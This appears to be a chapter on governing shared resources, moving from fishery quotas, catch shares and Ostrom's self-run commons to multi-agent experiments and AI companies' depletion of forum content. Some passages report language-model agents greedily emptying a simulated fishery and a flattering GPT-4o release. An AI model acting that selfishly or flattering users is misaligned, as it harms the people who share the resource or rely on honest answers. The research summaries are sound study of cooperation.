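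Regional differences are much larger than the change in the global figure. More than 85% of stocks are sustainable off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, around Australia and New Zealand, and in the Antarctic, while more than half are overfished off northwest Africa, according to Science Africa's *Overexploitation Depleting Fish Stocks, Sustainable Management Crucial* (2025). Tuna are hard for any one country to protect because they cross many borders, yet 87% of tuna and similar stocks were sustainable in 2021. JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research center, attributes this partly to management plans that fishing countries carry out through regional organizations.

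### Fishing rights

A total quota limits the catch but doesn't settle who gets it, so each crew has a reason to race for the fish before the others take them. Many governments have responded with catch shares, which entitle each holder to a fixed fraction of the quota. Someone with a 10% share of a 100-tonne quota can catch 10 tonnes at any time in the season, and can catch more if the stock recovers and the quota rises. In many systems the holder can also sell the share, so even a fisher who is about to retire can profit from a healthy stock.

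The best-known evidence is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), by Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham. They compared more than 11,000 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares. By 2003, the fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as those without them.

Governments didn't choose those 121 fisheries at random. Suppose that 10% of well-run fisheries collapse and 30% of badly run ones do, whether or not they use catch shares. If only well-run fisheries adopt catch shares, and three-quarters of the others are badly run, the collapse rates will be 10% and 25%. Catch shares would then seem to prevent more than half of collapses even though they had no effect. Costello and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing similar fisheries and following the same fisheries over time, and they still found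 a benefit. But they counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its record, and a catch can fall because managers have cut the quota to protect the fish.

It's also hard to separate the effects of catch shares from those of the rules that accompany them. In *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013) had to consider individual quotas on the west coast of North America alongside harvest control rules, seasonal closures, marine reserves, limits on accidental catch and rules about fishing gear. A catch share is a fraction of a limited total, so the limit may account for much of their effect.

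The limit still needs enforcement, because a fisher with a 1% share bears only about 1% of the loss from cheating. Catch shares can also harm small fishing communities when a few companies buy up most of the quota.

Exclusive rights also don't prevent depletion caused by impatience. The sole owner with γ = 0.7 and no fishing costs took every fish, and equally impatient shareholders would have reason to lobby for a quota that allowed the same. Preventing this kind of depletion requires a limit set by someone more patient. If the agent is a program, its designer can instead raise γ or have it maximize average reward, though either change makes training harder.

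### Rules that fishers make themselves

Users can also agree on limits without dividing the stock into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared pastures, forests, irrigation systems and fisheries that users had managed themselves, some for centuries. In the ones that lasted, outsiders had no access, users helped write the rules, and people who answered to the users watched for violations. Penalties usually started small and increased with repeated offenses.

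One of Ostrom's cases is the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers used to have violent disputes over the best sites. They listed the sites and began drawing lots for them each September. Every boat moves one site east each day for part of the season and one site west each day later on, so all the boats get a turn at the best sites. Monitoring takes almost no effort, because a boat that stays too long will still be there when the next one arrives. But the rotation settles who fishes where and doesn't limit the total catch, so the stock could decline even if every boat followed it.

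The open-access example shows why monitoring matters. The owner of a nineteenth boat gains 4.25 tonnes of fish a year. If neighbors catch nine out of ten violators, a fine of 5 tonnes is enough to deter the owner. If they catch only one in ten, the fine has to exceed 42.5 tonnes, about eight times the boat's annual catch. Few crews could pay that, and few neighbors would impose it on someone who might have made a mistake.

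These arrangements suit groups whose members can recognize each other and expect to stay. That makes them hard to copy on the high seas or among millions of anonymous users.

### Taking turns without talking

Artificial agents can learn something like the Alanya rotation. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained groups of up to 64 RL agents in a simulated fishery. Each agent saw its own last effort and reward, but not the stock or what the others did. In some groups, all the agents also saw a number that repeated in a fixed cycle, like the day of the week, and contained no information about the fish.

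When four agents received a signal that cycled through four numbers, two learned to fish on the first and third numbers, and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% of their maximum effort. When two agents received a cycle of three numbers, they took turns fishing on the first two and let the stock rest on the third.

The signal raised the group's total reward by an average of 258%, but the gain was below 10% where fish were plentiful and reached 3,306% in one setting with a scarce stock. With 32 or 64 agents, groups in difficult settings sustained the stock only if they had the signal, and no group sustained it in the scarcest settings. These agents all learned with PPO. Agents trained with another algorithm, DDPG, never found a sustainable strategy, with or without the signal.

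A signal helps agents coordinate but doesn't remove the gain from fishing out of turn. The agents also had up to 5,000 fresh fisheries to learn their convention in, and real fishers would not have that many.

Language-model agents can divide a stock without that practice if the prompt tells them how to think about it. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, the resource lasted 85% of the year when agents took the share their role suggested, and 32% when they tried to predict each other. Giving the predicting agents the same questions about roles and competition raised that figure only to 39%.

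Groups using the division method harvested an average of 400 units, compared with 600 for a group that takes the sustainable amount for twelve months. The groups did about as well when agents couldn't see the others' past harvests. But the prompt includes part of the answer, an instruction to look for a contested resource and split it. The method also works best when all the agents reason alike, and an agent that ignored its share would face no penalty.

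### Returning the catch

A penalty may deter overharvesting, but it doesn't restore the stock unless it returns the catch. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, one greedy outsider emptied a fishery shared with language-model agents within two or three rounds, and social pressure usually didn't stop it. When the researchers let a majority vote return an offender's catch to the pool immediately, outcomes improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the outsider worked less well, as did returning the catch after a delay.

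The lake in GovSim suggests why, since its remaining fish double each month up to a limit of 100 tons. If four agents each take 10 tons from a full lake and an outsider takes 55, only 5 tons remain.

- If the group returns the 55 tons at once, 60 tons remain and the lake is full again the next month.
- If it returns them a month later, the lake holds 65 tons. The group can then take only 15 if it wants a full lake the month after.
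- If it expels the outsider but doesn't recover the fish, the lake holds 10 tons, and refilling it as fast as possible means three months without fishing.

Restitution is possible only when someone can return what was harvested. Stored energy and money can be returned, but a dead fish can't breed, and a moderator can't recover an hour spent on a worthless paper. Conversation can sometimes help. Two recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it.

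### An allocation rule that people accepted

Some shared stocks have a manager who decides how much each user receives. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) used RL to design a rule for such a manager and tested it on people. Four players received points from a pool and chose how many to give back. Each returned point became 1.4 points, and the pool could hold at most 200.

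If the manager hands out the whole pool, players must return about 71% of it to refill it. When the manager divides the pool equally, a player who returns a point gets back only 0.35 in the next round, because the point grows to 1.4 and is split among four players. The manager can instead allocate points in proportion to what each player last returned. This rewards generosity, but a player who returns nothing even once never receives anything again.

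The RL manager first trained on neural networks that imitated human players. Forty groups of people then played under each rule for 40 rounds.

| Rule | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| RL manager | 65% | about 36% |

The RL manager also produced the largest total payout. It typically excluded players who returned little, then brought them back with a generous offer after one to five rounds. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full.

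Koster and colleagues turned this behavior into a formula. With R points in the pool, the manager divides a fraction (R/200)²² equally and the rest in proportion to past returns. The equal part is 100% when the pool is full, 32% at 190 points, 10% at 180 and almost nothing at 150. Like a harvest control rule, the formula becomes strict well before the stock runs out.

The formula did about as well as the first RL manager and shared the payout more equally. A retrained RL manager later earned more, but players found the formula fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. This is good evidence that brief, reversible exclusion can sustain a pool among strangers. But such exclusion requires a manager who controls all access, and the players risked only a small bonus.

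### Norms and laws among language-model agents

Groups without a manager have to make their own rules. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), compared two ways for language-model agents to do this. Agents could see and imitate what more successful peers had done, or they could propose a group norm and vote on it. Each run lasted 50 rounds unless the stock ran out or any agent starved first.

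| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Imitate successful peers | 17.6 |
| Both | about 23 |
| Vote on a norm | 27.1 |

The figure for both is calculated from the overall average. Voting without imitation worked best among agents that started with selfish instructions, whose groups lasted 38.2 rounds. This makes sense because imitation spreads the richest agent's strategy, and in a shared fishery that agent may be the one that has just overharvested. But the advantage of voting alone varied by model. GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with it, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3.

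Rehm let agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and adopt them by majority vote, and the simulation then enforced them. When the lake could feed all five agents, the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without starvation rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. With 40 runs per condition and several comparisons, this gain could be due to chance.

Laws hardly helped when the lake's capacity fell from 100 units to 56. The share of runs without starvation was 2.5% with laws and zero without. The lake could then supply 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five, so removing one agent early would have balanced supply and demand. Yet of the 118 proposals described to voters as removing named agents, 91 would have removed two or more, and only one of those passed. Agents were much more willing to limit catches, but catch limits alone could not feed all five.

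Giving the group a treasury of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%. If the lake had stayed healthy, the shortfall would have been at most 7 units a round, or 84 over the whole run, which the treasury could have covered. Most groups still failed because they had to both protect the lake and pass a law to distribute the money. Extended reasoning also raised the rate to 27.5%, but every success involved removing members. A single agent that could pass laws without a vote had a 15% success rate.

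Voting on rules seems most useful when everyone can gain from restraint. If the stock can't support all its users, the group also needs savings, another source of supply or an acceptable way to reduce demand.

### What companies have tried

The most successful remedy in deployed systems is a long-running holdout test, in which a company keeps a random group of users on a different treatment for months or years. It addresses misread stocks and delayed losses. Pandora's test revealed losses that a short trial would have missed, and Google cut its mobile ads after its own research. A holdout can also show that a company doesn't need to cut back, since Facebook's test found little measurable harm to how much current users valued the service.

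Holdout tests don't work when the treated and held-out groups draw on the same stock. If a company withheld its chatbot from 1% of programmers, their forum would still empty, because the other 99% would have stopped posting. Measuring that loss requires comparing whole forums or topics, as researchers did with Stack Overflow and Wikipedia. Even if a company measures the loss, it may not care enough to prevent it.

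Direct measures of the stock have been tested less. A company can ask users how much they would have to be paid to give up a service, or have experts check a random sample of highly rated answers, much as a research ship samples the whole sea instead of only the best fishing grounds. Such measures help only if a bad result can stop the harvest. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway.

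Some companies and projects have limited use directly, with mixed results. Submissions to arXiv rose in the first month of its cap, and curl's vulnerability reports returned after its month off. Snap adjusts ads to each user, which comes closer to a harvest control rule, although it weighs lost use against revenue rather than stopping at a threshold. Saig and Rosenfeld's schedule of breaks has worked only on simulated users.

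AI companies have begun paying for data, but there is little evidence that the payments sustain the people who write it. In 2024, Reddit agreed to license its content to Google and OpenAI, and Stack Overflow made deals with the same two companies. These deals pay the site's owner, but the volunteers who answer questions usually receive nothing. New questions on Stack Overflow fell by 73% the following year. The deals may have kept Stack Overflow running, but they didn't give programmers a new reason to post.

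Paying contributors directly would address this more closely. In Koren and colleagues' model of open-source software, keeping as many packages available as before would require each use through AI to bring a maintainer about 84% of what a direct user does, even after allowing for cheaper development. Nobody has tested whether payments of that size would keep maintainers working.

Payment also creates an incentive to fake the product. A forum that paid for each answer could attract made-up ones, as curl received made-up vulnerability reports. Someone would have to check the answers, which would use up their time, another limited stock.

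Even a well-designed payment to a website benefits the paying company's rivals unless the site can keep them out. Licensing therefore depends on blocking crawlers or winning in court, as Reddit is trying to do. Keeping rivals out could give a company a reason to pay for writing, much as it gave the orchard agent a reason to spare apples. But it would also close off text that readers, researchers and smaller companies now use for free.
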